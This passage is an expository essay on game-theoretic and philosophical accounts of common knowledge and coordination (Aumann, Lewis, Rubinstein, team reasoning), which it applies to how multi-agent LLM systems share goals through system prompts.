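Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, asked what players need to know for their choices to form an equilibrium. Their simplest result requires very little knowledge of the other players' minds. If each player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will choose, then their choices form an equilibrium. This follows from the definition of an equilibrium, in which each player makes its best choice given what the others do.

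The players don't need to know each other's payoffs, or even that the others are rational. If A knows that B is going to place 4, it doesn't matter whether A also knows that B wants to meet. Goal disclosure isn't necessary here any more than it is sufficient. (Nor does the result guarantee that players reach the best equilibrium. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, both players choose an option that pays each of them 1, although another would have paid each of them 2, because each correctly expects the other to do so.)

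Players often have only a conjecture about what the others will choose, which may cover several options, such as an even chance of place 4 or place 7. Aumann and Brandenburger proved that if two players know the payoffs, know that both are rational and know each other's conjectures, those conjectures form an equilibrium.

To see why, suppose B thinks that A might go to place 4. B knows that A is rational, and knows A's conjecture and payoffs, so place 4 must be a best choice for A given that conjecture and those payoffs. The same reasoning applies to every choice that B thinks A might make, and to every choice that A thinks B might make.

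Mutual knowledge is enough for this proof, contrary to what many game theorists had written. Aumann himself had claimed in 1987 that all of game theory assumes common knowledge. He and Brandenburger later wrote that this claim had seemed sound at the time but no longer did.

Even knowing each other's conjectures doesn't guarantee that two agents will meet. In the ten-places game, the conjectures form an equilibrium whenever both agents spread their expectations evenly over the same set of places. That set can contain any number of places from one to ten, which gives 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 equilibria. With k places in the set, each agent puts its chance of a meeting at one in k, so the agents can be sure of meeting only if the set contains a single place. Two agents that each expect the other to choose completely at random, and know this about each other, satisfy all the conditions but will usually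 fail to meet.

| What two rational agents know | What follows in any game | What follows in the ten-places game |
|---|---|---|
| The payoffs and their rationality, as common knowledge | Both make rationalizable choices | All 100 pairs of choices are possible |
| The payoffs, their rationality and each other's conjectures | The conjectures form an equilibrium | Their expected chance of meeting is anywhere from one in ten to certainty |
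| Their own payoffs and each other's choices | The choices form an equilibrium | They meet |

For three or more players, the guarantee also requires a common prior and common knowledge of the players' conjectures, although payoffs and rationality still need only be mutual knowledge. One reason is that two players may disagree about what a third will do, but problems can arise even when they agree.

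Aumann and Brandenburger describe a game in which Rowena and Colin each choose heads or tails. Rowena wins if they match and Colin wins if they differ, so in equilibrium each is equally likely to choose either. A third player, Matt, can take a sure payoff of 2 or bet that the two will match, which pays 3 if they do and nothing otherwise. If the choices are independent, the bet is worth 1.5 on average, so Matt should take the sure payoff. But if Matt thinks each player is equally likely to choose heads or tails and still expects them to match three times in four, the bet is worth 2.25 to him and he takes it.

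Aumann and Brandenburger construct a case in which three players know each other's overall conjectures, agree about what each individual will do, share a common prior, and have common knowledge that they are all rational. One player, Matt, still bets, and the result is not an equilibrium. Even if everyone knows that everyone knows the conjectures, and so on to any finite number of levels, the result need not be an equilibrium.

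The campaign simulation had ten cooperating agents, so the stricter conditions apply to it. But these conditions are sufficient, not necessary, because players can also reach an equilibrium by accident. So the campaign agents' coordination doesn't show that they had common knowledge of anyone's conjectures.

The theorems do help identify what goal disclosure leaves out. An agent that knows the goal and who shares it knows a lot about the others' payoffs, but it still has to conjecture which actions they will take. A list of names gives it no basis for that conjecture unless the names suggest how those agents behave. The Teammate Awareness prompt also included an order to coordinate, but that order didn't specify an action either.

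Aumann and Brandenburger thought that players might sometimes know each other's conjectures. In their example, a woman buying a car has seen the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, so she knows what he expects of her, though he may not know that she does. A designer could do something similar by giving each agent a record of what earlier agents chose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theorems of this kind don't explain how agents come to have common knowledge of each other's beliefs, and that philosophers and social scientists have made only limited progress on the question.

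### How shared experience creates expectations

In *Convention* (1969), Lewis had proposed one answer, that people form expectations from what they have experienced together. Suppose A and B met at place 4 yesterday by luck. Both remember the meeting, and it gives each of them reason to think the other remembers it and to expect that both will go back there today.

Lewis added the assumption that both agents know they have the same background information and draw conclusions in the same way. If the meeting leads A to expect B at place 4, A can then infer that it leads B to expect A there. B can make the same inference about A, and A can work out that B can do so. An endless series of expectations about expectations follows from a few ordinary facts about one public event. Lewis's account concerns what people have reason to believe, so no one has to think the whole series through. He later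 regretted the term "common knowledge", because what people have reason to believe in this way may be false.

If the agents keep returning to place 4, they have a convention. Lewis defines a convention as a regularity in how people act in a recurring situation, which everyone follows and expects everyone else to follow. Their preferences must be roughly aligned, and they must want everyone to follow the regularity so long as nearly everyone does. There must also be an alternative that would have worked the same way. All of this must be common knowledge.

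This last requirement excludes a case that would otherwise fit. Suppose A goes to place 4 only because it thinks B goes there mindlessly, and B goes there only because it thinks the same of A. They meet every time, but each is wrong about why the other turns up. Lewis didn't think this should count as a convention. The same mistake could occur at any higher level. For example, A could be wrong about what B thinks of A.

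A state in Aumann's framework already includes what everyone does, so the framework can represent an agent that knows where its partner is going without explaining how the agent found out. Lewis's account does explain this, but it relies on induction. Yesterday's meeting suggests where to meet today, without guaranteeing it, and only to agents that generalise from it in the same way. Suppose two agents met yesterday at place 4, which had the only fountain, and today the fountain is at place 7. "Go where we met" and "go to the fountain" are both reasonable lessons, but they lead to different places. Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden argued in 2003 that this reliance on what one fact suggests to people makes Lewis's account radically different from Aumann's. Peter Vanderschraaf and Giacomo Sillari consider the two easier to reconcile.

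Ken Binmore and Richard Moore have both attacked Lewis's requirement of common knowledge, questioning whether people need to know so much about one another. Aumann and Brandenburger's simplest result gives them some support, since agents that correctly predict each other's choices are in equilibrium even if they understand nothing deeper about each other. Lewis could reply that he was defining conventions, not listing every way people can coordinate.

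Tyler Burge objected that people can follow a convention without knowing that it has an alternative. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. Burge argued that their language is still conventional, because it arose by historical accident and they could have learned a different one just as easily. If he is right, agents can follow a convention without realising that they have solved a coordination problem.

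Other critics disagree with Lewis about what counts as a convention. Margaret Gilbert pointed out that a social circle may have a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties even though few of its members still do. Sugden argued that conventions about property don't need to solve coordination problems. Two people who want the same object may follow the rule that whoever already has it fights for it and the other gives way, but neither wants the other to fight. *Convention for One* (2026) argues that even one person can have conventions, as a way of coordinating with their past and future selves. These objections are mostly about the definition of convention, and they don't undermine Lewis's explanation of how a past success can lead people to expect another.

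Like shared experience, a signal that everyone can see can align expectations without discussion. Brian Skyrms and Vanderschraaf have argued that many conventions work through such signals, traffic lights being one example. Suppose two people want to have dinner together but prefer different restaurants. Each gets 2 if they meet at their own favourite, 1 if they meet at the other's and nothing if they miss each other. If they randomise separately, using equilibrium probabilities, each can expect only 2/3. If both go to one restaurant when a public coin toss comes up heads and to the other when it comes up tails, each can expect 1.5. But the toss helps only if both know which restaurant goes with heads, and that expectation also has to come from somewhere.

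### Knowing a partner's strategy

A strategy is a rule for what to do in each situation. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) develops a logic that distinguishes knowing another agent's strategy from knowing that a third agent knows it, and so on up to common knowledge. Earlier logics mostly assumed either that agents knew nothing about each other's strategies or that all strategies were common knowledge.

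Sierra Miranda and Studer illustrate the difference with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards but their own. Players win or lose together by laying cards in ascending order, so they all know they share a goal. In a simplified version, B holds a 1 and C, who plays after B, holds a 2. It is A's turn to give a hint. A could tell B about the 1, and B would play it. But telling C about the 2 could get both cards played with one hint. If B realises that A would give this hint only if B had a 1, B plays the 1 and C follows with the 2.

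This works only if B knows A's strategy, which is to give C the hint if B has a 1 and otherwise to tell B that it doesn't have one. A player who didn't know the strategy would learn nothing about its own cards from the hint to C. A also needs to know that B knows the strategy, to be confident that B will understand. These two levels of knowledge are enough for A to choose the better hint, but both must be about the strategy, and common knowledge of the goal can't replace them.

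The same paper includes a case that does require common knowledge of a strategy. Two agents, A and B, must agree on a number, with one starting with 0 and the other with 1. They exchange numbers over a reliable channel, so both starting numbers are common knowledge. A then chooses by a fixed rule, either "take the smaller number" or "take the larger number", and doesn't announce its choice. Sierra Miranda and Studer proved that A's choice is common knowledge if and only if A's rule is.

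If B doesn't know the rule, B can't tell whether A chose 0 or 1. If B knows the rule but A doesn't know that B knows it, A can't be sure that B knows the result. Each missing level of knowledge about the rule removes a level of knowledge about the choice.

Common knowledge is needed partly because Sierra Miranda and Studer count the agents as agreeing on a number only if it is common knowledge between them. If the agents just had to produce the same number, B would only need to know A's rule and apply it. Without the rule, B could only guess between the two acceptable answers, even though both agents know their goal, who they are working with and what those answers are. A could also announce its choice, and then B wouldn't need to know the rule.

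## Must every agent know that the others were told?

A designer can give agents their teammates' names privately, as in the blind-copied email about the fountain, or publicly, so that every agent also sees that the others have the names.

How much this matters depends on what an agent loses by acting when its partner doesn't. In the ten-places game, it loses nothing. If A's instructions recommend place 4, A should go there even if it thinks B probably never saw the recommendation, because any chance that B saw it makes place 4 a better choice than the other nine. This matters more when an agent loses a lot by acting alone and staying out is safe.

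### Is a system prompt private?

An agent sees only its own system prompt, so a line in that prompt is private unless it describes what the other agents received. A learns who its teammates are from the line "Your teammates are B and C", but B's prompt might contain the same list, a different list or none. A can guess that the designer used one template for every agent, and will often be right. In Orlando and colleagues' simulation, each agent's prompt also included an order to coordinate with the named users, which suggests but doesn't establish that those users had the same order.

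The designer could add the sentence "B and C have received this same message, including this sentence." The last three words make the sentence refer to itself, so it covers every level of knowledge about the others' knowledge at once. Without them, A would learn that B has the list, but not that B knows A has it. De Freitas and colleagues describe common knowledge with a similar loop, in which two people know about an event and also know about this very state of knowledge. The designer's sentence works only on agents that trust it, since A could not tell a false copy from a true one.

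*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) uses an old puzzle to show that the same words can have very different effects in private and in public. Alice and Bob are playing with other children, and both get mud on their foreheads. Each child can see every forehead except their own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone can prove that their own forehead is muddy. The children are clever and truthful, and they all answer at the same time.

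Alice and Bob each knew before the father's announcement that somebody was muddy, because each could see mud on the other. Both answer no to the first question. Alice then reasons that if her own forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and would have concluded from the announcement that he was muddy. He said no, so she must be muddy too. Bob reasons the same way, and both answer yes the second time. If the father had instead told each child privately, without the other noticing, Alice would have had no reason to think Bob had heard the news, and she could not have learned anything from his "no".

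Computers can't gather to hear an announcement, but Halpern and Moses describe a substitute. Licensed drivers all know what a red light means, and each knows that the others do, because nobody gets a licence without learning it. The equivalent for machines is information that each is certain to have before it enters the system. A system prompt could work this way if every agent knew that no agent ever starts without the same text. Similarly, if all the machines' knowledge comes from one memory that they all read, whatever one of them knows is common knowledge.

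### Two generals and a messenger

Without such a guarantee, agents might try to create common knowledge by confirming that they got the message. To show why this fails, Halpern and Moses use the coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978.

Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hilltops above an enemy. They will win if they attack together, and either will lose if it attacks alone. The generals have not agreed on a plan, and neither will attack unless sure that the other will. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. On this night, the messenger gets through every time.

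General A sends General B a message to attack at dawn, and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, and B won't attack without it, so A needs a confirmation. B sends one, and it arrives. Now A knows that B knows the plan. But B doesn't know that the confirmation arrived, and realises that A won't attack without it, so B needs A to confirm the confirmation. Each message that arrives adds one level of knowledge, but its sender doesn't know whether it arrived.

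No procedure can solve this problem. Suppose one did, so that neither general ever attacked alone, and take the smallest number of delivered messages after which both attack. That number can't be zero, because B would then know nothing of the plan. Whoever sends the last message can't know whether it arrived, and so would attack even if it were lost. The other general would then have to attack too. Both would therefore attack after one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the choice of the smallest number.

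*A computer scientist looks at game theory* connects this to common knowledge. If messages can fail, the generals can never have common knowledge that one has arrived, but any procedure that guarantees a joint attack requires them to have common knowledge of the attack when they make it. Halpern and Moses argue that practical networks can't strictly attain common knowledge, because it requires a simultaneity that the networks can't guarantee. They propose weaker substitutes, such as everyone learning a fact within a fixed time. They also suggest that machines may safely treat a fact as common knowledge, even though it isn't, if nothing the machines will ever encounter contradicts that assumption.

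The generals' problem depends on the assumptions that they have no plan in advance and that they insist on certainty. If they had agreed beforehand to attack at dawn, they would have needed no messenger. A designer can likewise write a plan into every prompt before the agents start. The demand for certainty seems even easier to give up, since real generals take risks.

### The electronic mail game

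Giving it up doesn't always help. The players in Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) weigh probabilities in the ordinary way, and they can still be stuck on the safe choice after any number of messages. A simplified version shows why.

A and B each choose whether to act or abstain. Abstaining always pays 0. If conditions are good, acting together pays each agent 10 and acting alone costs 30. If conditions are bad, acting costs 30 whatever the partner does. An agent that knows conditions are good, and thinks its partner will act with probability p, expects this from acting:

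10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30

This is positive only if p is above 0.75, so the agent needs to be at least 75% sure of its partner.

Only A can see the conditions. They are good with probability 0.49, a figure from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. If they are good, A's computer automatically emails B's, and the two computers keep replying to each other until a message gets lost. Each message has a one in a hundred chance of being lost. Each agent then sees how many messages its own computer sent before making its choice.

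| What the agent sees | What may have happened | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| A's computer sent 0 | Conditions are bad | Abstain |
| B's computer sent 0 | Conditions are bad (99%), or A's message got lost (1%) | Abstain |
| A's computer sent 1 | A's message got lost (50.3%), or B's reply did (49.7%) | If A's message got lost, B abstains. A can be at most 49.7% sure of B, so A abstains |
| B's computer sent 1 | B's reply got lost (50.3%), or A's second message did (49.7%) | If B's reply got lost, A abstains, so B abstains |
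| A's computer sent 2 | A's second message got lost (50.3%), or B's second reply did (49.7%) | If A's message got lost, B abstains, so A abstains |

An agent that stops hearing from its partner should always think it slightly more likely that its own last message was lost than that the reply was, because the reply can be lost only if the message arrived. Every further row of the table therefore follows the same pattern. When conditions are good, the computers send a hundred messages on average before one fails. In a typical run, both agents know that conditions are good, know that the other knows, and so on for about a hundred levels, yet both abstain. If good conditions were common knowledge, both could act, each rightly expecting the other to act too.

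This result depends on several assumptions, and changing any of them can restore coordination. One is that the loss from acting alone is larger than the gain from acting together. If that loss were 5 instead of 30 when conditions were good, an agent would need to be only one-third sure that its partner would act, and the 49.7% in the third row would be enough. The reasoning also depends on its starting point, which is A's knowledge that acting would sometimes be a mistake whatever B did.

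The automatic replies also stop the agents from acting, even though they are meant to confirm that messages arrived. Suppose instead that A's computer sends one message and B's can't answer. When conditions are good, A is 99% sure that B has the message, and if B receives it, B knows that A sent it. Both can then act, and A's expected payoff is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 30 = 9.6.

Finally, the agents have to follow every step of the argument and expect each other to do so. After a hundred messages, the argument has about a hundred steps. If A thinks B will probably lose patience and act after seeing three or four messages, A should act as well.

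*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* changes the game so that a mediator informs both players and neither depends on a reply from the other. Mutual knowledge can then be enough for the players to coordinate, provided messages fail rarely enough for the given payoffs. A developer who writes each agent's system prompt plays much the same role as this mediator. If each agent knows that the developer writes to both, and each message independently has a 1% chance of failing, an agent that receives its message can be 99% sure that its partner received one too.

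### How sure is sure enough?

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, defined this kind of near-certainty precisely. Their definition sets a minimum level of confidence, p, such as 0.9. A fact is common p-belief when all the agents are at least that confident of it, all are at least that confident that they all are, and the same holds at every further level. When p is 1, this is essentially the usual definition of common knowledge.

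As with Aumann's definition, we can test for common p-belief without going through the endless list. An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone gives it a probability of at least p. A fact is common p-belief if some p-evident event has happened, and everyone gives the fact a probability of at least p whenever that event happens.

In the mediator's case, whenever both messages arrive, each agent has its own message and is 99% sure that the other agent's arrived, so the event "both messages arrived" is 0.99-evident. Each agent is also certain that conditions are good, so this is common 0.99-belief. That is above the 0.75 that the payoffs require, so both agents can follow the rule "act if you have the message" without a public announcement.

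The electronic mail game fails the same test. The event "at least five messages arrived" isn't even 0.5-evident. If exactly five arrived, A sent the fifth, has received no reply, and thinks it more likely than not that the fifth was lost. A therefore gives the event a probability below one-half. The same reasoning applies to "at least fifty messages arrived".

When two agents must act together to gain, each needs enough confidence that the other will act. The confidence required is the loss from acting alone divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from acting together. If the gain is 10, an agent needs 75% confidence when the loss is 30, 50% when it is 10 and about 9% when it is 1. A campaign agent that re-shares a teammate's post loses very little if the teammate never returns the favour, so a private list of names could well be enough for that sort of cooperation.

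Coordination can be harder in larger groups. Suppose an agent needs all nine of its teammates to act, and each has the message with the same probability, independently of the others. To be 75% sure that all nine have it, the agent must be about 97% sure that each one does. But if a single template produced all the prompts, either all the teammates have the message or none do, so the agent only needs to be 75% sure that the template included it.

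Even common knowledge that conditions are good doesn't guarantee that agents will act, because an agent that expects its partner to abstain should abstain too.

### How people respond to public information

*The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (Thomas et al., 2014) tested whether people care about these distinctions when money is at stake. Participants played butchers and bakers. Each could work alone for a small, certain profit, or make hot dogs and buns with a partner for a larger one, which they got only if the partner made the same choice. The researchers varied what each participant knew about the larger profit. The percentages are round figures that Kyle Thomas gave in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015).

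| Level of knowledge | What the participant knew | Share who tried to work together |
|---|---|---|
| Private | Working together would pay more | About 15% |
| Shared | The partner knew this too, and in one version also knew that the participant knew | About 50% |
| Common | A loudspeaker had announced it to everyone | About 85% |

The effect is very large and comes from four experiments on 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. It looks even larger for pairs, since both partners had to take the risk. Two people with common knowledge would both take it about 72% of the time, compared with 25% for two with shared knowledge and 2% for two with private knowledge.

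The result in the middle row fits the theory less well. Participants with shared knowledge know only that their partner also knows. The partner may have just private knowledge, and about 85% of people with private knowledge played safe. A strict reasoner would therefore hesitate, yet half the participants with shared knowledge went ahead. They may have stopped after a step or two of reasoning, or hoped that their partners would stop there.

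*The Role of Mentalizing in Coordinating Cooperative Behavior and Social Norm Cognition* (Deutchman, 2023) reports later experiments that come closer to the choice between private and public disclosure. Participants were told they were in a group of six, and each could put 30 cents into a common pot or keep it. If enough people contributed, the experimenters doubled the pot and divided it equally; otherwise the contributions were lost. In the private and common knowledge conditions, participants learned how many contributors the group needed. Those in the common knowledge condition also read that everyone had seen the same instructions and knew that the others had, while those in the private condition read that they couldn't be certain what the rest had seen.

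Publicity helped, but much less than in the butcher and baker game. In the first experiment, 76% of participants contributed when the information was public and 69% when it was private. In the second, 80% and 74% did. The differences were statistically significant. The effect may be smaller because participants in an online study can guess that everybody reads the same instructions, just as an agent can guess that its designer used a template. The games also differed in other ways.

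Deutchman also asked participants how many of the others would contribute. People with public information expected more contributors, and in the second experiment they were about nine points more certain of their prediction on a 100-point scale. Once the analysis accounted for how many contributors people expected, the type of information no longer predicted what they did. This suggests that publicity worked by changing what people expected one another to do, as the theory predicts.

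People were more willing to contribute than the payoffs justified. When all six players had to contribute, success would earn each player 30 cents and failure would cost each contributor 30 cents. A player who cared only about money therefore needed to be at least 50% sure that all five others would contribute. In the first experiment, 78% of players in this condition contributed with public information and 65% with private information. At those rates, all five others would contribute about 29% of the time with public information and 12% with private information, so contributors could expect to lose money on average in both cases.

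In another of Deutchman's studies, children used common knowledge to solve coordination problems by the age of six.

The experiments by De Freitas and colleagues suggest a reason why people take chances on private information. When the two security guards each watched from hiding as the coffee spilled, neither had any grounds for a belief about what the other knew. Participants still gave such beliefs certainty ratings of 30% to 36%. Two of the three researchers made a similar mistake, assuming that one of their conditions justified an extra layer of belief, until the third spotted the error. However, participants were judging characters in a story and risked nothing on their answers.

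### Can language models keep track of who knows what?

Researchers have often tested language models with short stories about false beliefs that resemble stories the models may have been trained on. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) used a coordination game instead. Two copies of a model each received a profession and a list of four words, and had to choose the same word without communicating. In one scenario the players were a tailor and a surgeon, and the words were "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The prompts stated who knew whose profession.

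If both players know both professions, they can choose "stitches", which relates to both. If the tailor knows that its partner is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor, the tailor should choose "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring. If neither knows the other's profession, Rocca and colleagues expected both to choose "bicycle", which is unrelated to either profession.

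| Who knew the partner's profession | How often most models matched on the expected word | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | Less than half the time | Nearly always |
| One player | About 20–30% | Nearly always |
| Neither player | 10–30% when told to consider what the other player knew, and almost never otherwise | Struggled unless told to consider this |

Most of the 14 models did better than chance when only one player knew, though not by enough to rely on. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word in one game out of sixteen. The better-informed player often chose its own word, or the word that connected the two professions, as if its partner knew what it knew. When neither player knew, at least one usually picked the word for its own profession. Some models correctly described what each player knew but still chose the wrong word.

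The study used only ten scenarios, and every model played only against itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best results, also wrote the scenarios and classified the models' reasoning, which may have favoured it. More capable models have come out since. The prompts also don't quite establish the common knowledge that Rocca and colleagues say they do. When only the tailor is informed, the surgeon reads that the tailor knows the surgeon's profession, but not that the tailor knows the surgeon hasn't been told the tailor's. This could matter because a tailor that thought the surgeon knew both professions would choose "stitches".

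Rocca and colleagues varied whether the players knew each other's identity, not whether they knew that they shared a goal, and the prompts always included something about what the partner knew. No study seems to have compared language-model agents given only a list of teammates with agents also told that everyone had the same list. The theory predicts little difference between them for actions with little downside, such as re-sharing a post, and a larger difference for actions that leave an agent worse off if it acts alone. But the difference might be hard to find in models that make the tailor's mistake of assuming that their teammates know whatever they know, because they will treat a private list as if it were public.

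## Is a shared goal enough when one outcome is best for everyone?

The ten meeting places are hard to choose between because they are all alike. Many shared goals have one outcome that everyone likes best, but knowing this is not always enough for people to reach it. In experiments, people nearly always reach the best outcome if their payoffs match exactly and they lose little by missing it. When aiming for it is risky, they often settle for something worse, and large groups have ended up with the worst result available.

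### How closely do the agents' payoffs match?

Agents with the same goal can be aligned to different degrees. Their payoffs may be identical, so that each always gets what the other gets. They may agree only about which outcome is best, so that in other outcomes one can do well while the other does badly. Or their interests may partly overlap, so that each has a different favourite outcome but both prefer to coordinate.

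| Match between the payoffs | Example | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Identical in every outcome | Hi-Lo | Both choose High: 10 each. Both choose Low: 1 each. Different choices: 0 each |
| Agreement on the best outcome only | Stag hunt | Both hunt the stag: 9 each. Both hunt hares: 7 each. One of each: 0 for the stag hunter, 8 for the hare hunter |
| Partly overlapping | Choosing a restaurant | At either person's favourite: 2 for that person, 1 for the other. Different restaurants: 0 each |

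The Prisoner's Dilemma, where betrayal tempts both players, is a harsher case of partial overlap.

Giving two agents the same goal in their system prompts doesn't determine which row they belong in. Two campaign agents that care only about their candidate's votes have identical payoffs. Their interests match less closely if each also wants attention for its own posts and must decide whether to use a step to promote a teammate's instead.

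### Why choose High?

Schelling described games like Hi-Lo in 1960, and the economist Michael Bacharach later gave them the name. Two agents each choose High or Low without talking. Suppose A thinks B will choose High with probability p. A then expects 10p from High and 1 − p from Low, so High is better if

10p > 1 − p, or p > 1/11

A should choose High if it is more than about 9% sure that B will. But ordinary best-response reasoning, in which each agent asks what it should do given what the other will do, doesn't exclude Low. If A is sure that B will choose Low, A should choose Low too. The same chain of expectations that could lead an agent to any of the ten places can make A sure of this. Both choosing Low is therefore an equilibrium, even though each agent gets a tenth of what it would get if both chose High.

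Natalie Gold and Andrew Colman report in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* that virtually everyone chooses High in practice. High seems obviously rational, but explaining why it is rational is a puzzle.

High is A's better choice if the chance that B will choose High is above 1/11, but standard game theory gives A no reason to think it is. One proposed reason is that A has no idea what B will do and so should treat B's two options as equally likely, which makes High worth 5 and Low worth 0.5. Gold and Colman call this a fallacy, because B doesn't choose at random. If the argument is sound, B can follow it too and will certainly choose High, so A was wrong to put the chance at one-half. High is better for A at either figure, but that doesn't justify putting the chance above 1/11 in the first place.

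Cognitive hierarchy theory offers a psychological explanation of why people choose High. The simplest players in the theory choose at random. Players one level up assume that everyone else is choosing at random, so they choose High. Players at the next level expect those one level below to choose High, so they choose it too. Many people may well think this way, but the theory attributes their success to each player's mistaken assumption that the others think less deeply than they do.

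People may also expect others to choose as they do, in which case A is in effect choosing between 10 and 1. Most decision theorists reject this reasoning, because A's choice is only evidence of what B will choose and doesn't cause it. (Two copies of one language model with the same prompt would have better grounds for the expectation than two strangers, though the objection about causes would still apply.)

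Perhaps the players imagine what they would agree on if they could talk, which would obviously be High, and then act on it. Gold and Colman object that no agreement has taken place, and that an imaginary one gives neither player reason to expect the other to keep it. They make a similar objection to salience.

### Payoff dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to solve the problem by adding a rule. In their 1988 theory of equilibrium selection, rational players choose a payoff-dominant equilibrium whenever there is one. An outcome is payoff-dominant if every player gets more from it than from any other outcome. Under this rule, players choose High in Hi-Lo.

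But the rule assumes what it should explain. Harsanyi and Selten knew this and called the rule a temporary solution. They also doubted that talking could replace it. They wrote, in a passage that Clark, Kay and Sefton later quoted, that free communication "in itself may not help" unless the players already regard payoff dominance as part of rationality.

Harsanyi abandoned the rule in 1995 and relied on risk dominance, which favours the safer equilibrium when players are unsure of each other. With two options and symmetrical payoffs, the risk-dominant option is the one with the higher expected payoff against a partner who is equally likely to choose either. In Hi-Lo that is still High, which averages 5 compared with 0.5 for Low. In the stag hunt it is hunting hares, which averages 7.5 compared with 4.5 for hunting the stag.

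### Would it help if the agents cared more about each other?

In Hi-Lo it would make no difference. Suppose each agent maximises a weighted sum of the two payoffs:

λ × own payoff + (1 − λ) × partner's payoff

An agent with λ = 1 is selfish, and one with λ = 0 cares only about its partner. Because the two payoffs are always equal in Hi-Lo, the weighted sum is 10, 1 or 0 whatever λ is. The game still has the same two equilibria, and neither agent has a new reason to expect the other to choose High. Agents with identical payoffs already fully share a goal, so strengthening their commitment to it can't solve the problem of choosing between the equilibria.

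### Team reasoning

Bacharach and Robert Sugden proposed keeping the payoffs the same but having each agent ask "what should we do?", an approach called team reasoning. The agent compares the possible combinations of choices and, if exactly one is best for the group, does its part in that combination. In Hi-Lo, the best combination is both choosing High, so the agent chooses High without having to work out what to do if its partner chooses Low.

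Bacharach thought that whether someone reasons as "I" or "we" depends on how they see the situation, and he suggested that games with one plainly best outcome tend to prompt people to think as a group. Sugden thought people could choose to reason this way when everyone stood to gain, though rationality didn't require it.

The obvious difficulty with the theory is that doing one's part in the best combination works only if the partner does the same. Gold and Colman, who defend team reasoning, get their solution to Hi-Lo by assuming common knowledge that both players use it. That seems to replace one unexplained expectation, that the partner will choose High, with another, that the partner will use team reasoning.

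In Bacharach's version, a team reasoner weighs the probability that its partner is one too, then does whatever is best for the group. This can leave the individual worse off. In a standard Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray, while a lone betrayer gets 5 and the victim gets nothing. A team reasoner who adds up the payoffs will cooperate and get nothing even with a partner who is certain to betray, because a total of 5 is better than a total of 2.

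To avoid that result, Sugden proposed that people join in only if everyone benefits and they have reason to believe the others will join in too. According to Gold and Colman, that reason might come from an existing convention or from an announcement over a loudspeaker. Public goal disclosure might therefore support team reasoning where a private list of names would not. But Sugden later also counted a convention as benefiting everyone if it left them all better off than they could guarantee by themselves. Both players choosing Low meets this condition, so his theory no longer explains why people choose High.

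Gold and Colman doubt that any argument can show that rational individuals ought to identify with a group, though others have looked for one. Anyone comparing the options "I" and "we" must already do so from either an individual's or a group's point of view. They think the case for identifying with a group has to rest on morality. This is a serious gap in a theory of human rationality but matters less for designing software, since a developer can instruct every agent to ask what the team should do. The Teammate Awareness prompt's instruction to coordinate came close to this.

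*Testing team reasoning* (2022) points out that it's hard to tell from people's choices in Hi-Lo whether they use team reasoning, because cognitive hierarchy theory also predicts High. The study instead used games in which all the options have equal payoffs, and found that how strongly people identify with their group is related to how they coordinate. In such games, team reasoning alone can't single out an option.

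### When the best outcome is risky

The philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau imagined hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though each could catch a hare alone. In Aumann's version of the game, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt the stag, and one who hunts it alone gets nothing. A hunter who goes after hares gets 8 if the other hunts the stag and 7 if both hunt hares, perhaps because they chase the same one.

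If A thinks B will hunt the stag with probability p, A expects 9p from hunting the stag and 8p + 7(1 − p) from hunting hares. The stag is the better choice only if p is above 7/8. The hunters agree about which outcome is best, and know that they agree, but each has to be more than 87.5% sure that the other will hunt the stag, compared with 9% for the better option in Hi-Lo.

Caring about each other helps. If each hunter values the other's catch as much as their own, we can replace both payoffs with their average. Hunting the stag together is still worth 9 and hunting hares together 7, but a mismatch is now worth 4 to each of them. The probability each hunter must assign to the other hunting the stag, for joining in to be worthwhile, falls from 7/8 to 3/8. Hunting hares together remains an equilibrium, though, because someone who expects the other to hunt hares gets 7 by doing the same and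 only 4 by going after the stag.

### Is a promise worth anything?

Aumann argued in 1990 that promising each other to hunt the stag might not help the hunters. If A plans to hunt the stag, A wants B to hunt it too. If A secretly plans to hunt hares, A still wants B to hunt the stag, since A then gets 8 instead of 7. A would make the promise in both cases, so B learns nothing from it about what A will do. This argument persuaded Harsanyi to give up payoff dominance.

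The argument doesn't apply when payoffs are identical. In Hi-Lo, an agent that plans to choose Low wants its partner to choose Low too, because a match on Low is worth 1 and a mismatch is worth nothing. Falsely announcing High would only hurt the agent. More generally, an agent has nothing to gain by misleading a partner with the same payoffs, because the partner will use accurate information about the agent's plan to get the result they both want. Game theorists call a message self-signalling if the sender wants the receiver to believe it only when it's true.

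Joseph Farrell replied in 1988, before Aumann's argument appeared in print, that the argument depends on when the sender decides what to do. It is compelling if A has already settled on hares and then picks a message. But if A sends the message first and expects B to believe it, A does best to hunt the stag as promised, which yields 9 instead of 8. In 1996 Farrell and Matthew Rabin agreed that Aumann's logic had force but suspected that talking would still lead most hunters to choose the stag.

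Several experiments have compared how often pairs reach the best outcome with and without messages. In all of them, players could break their promises without penalty.

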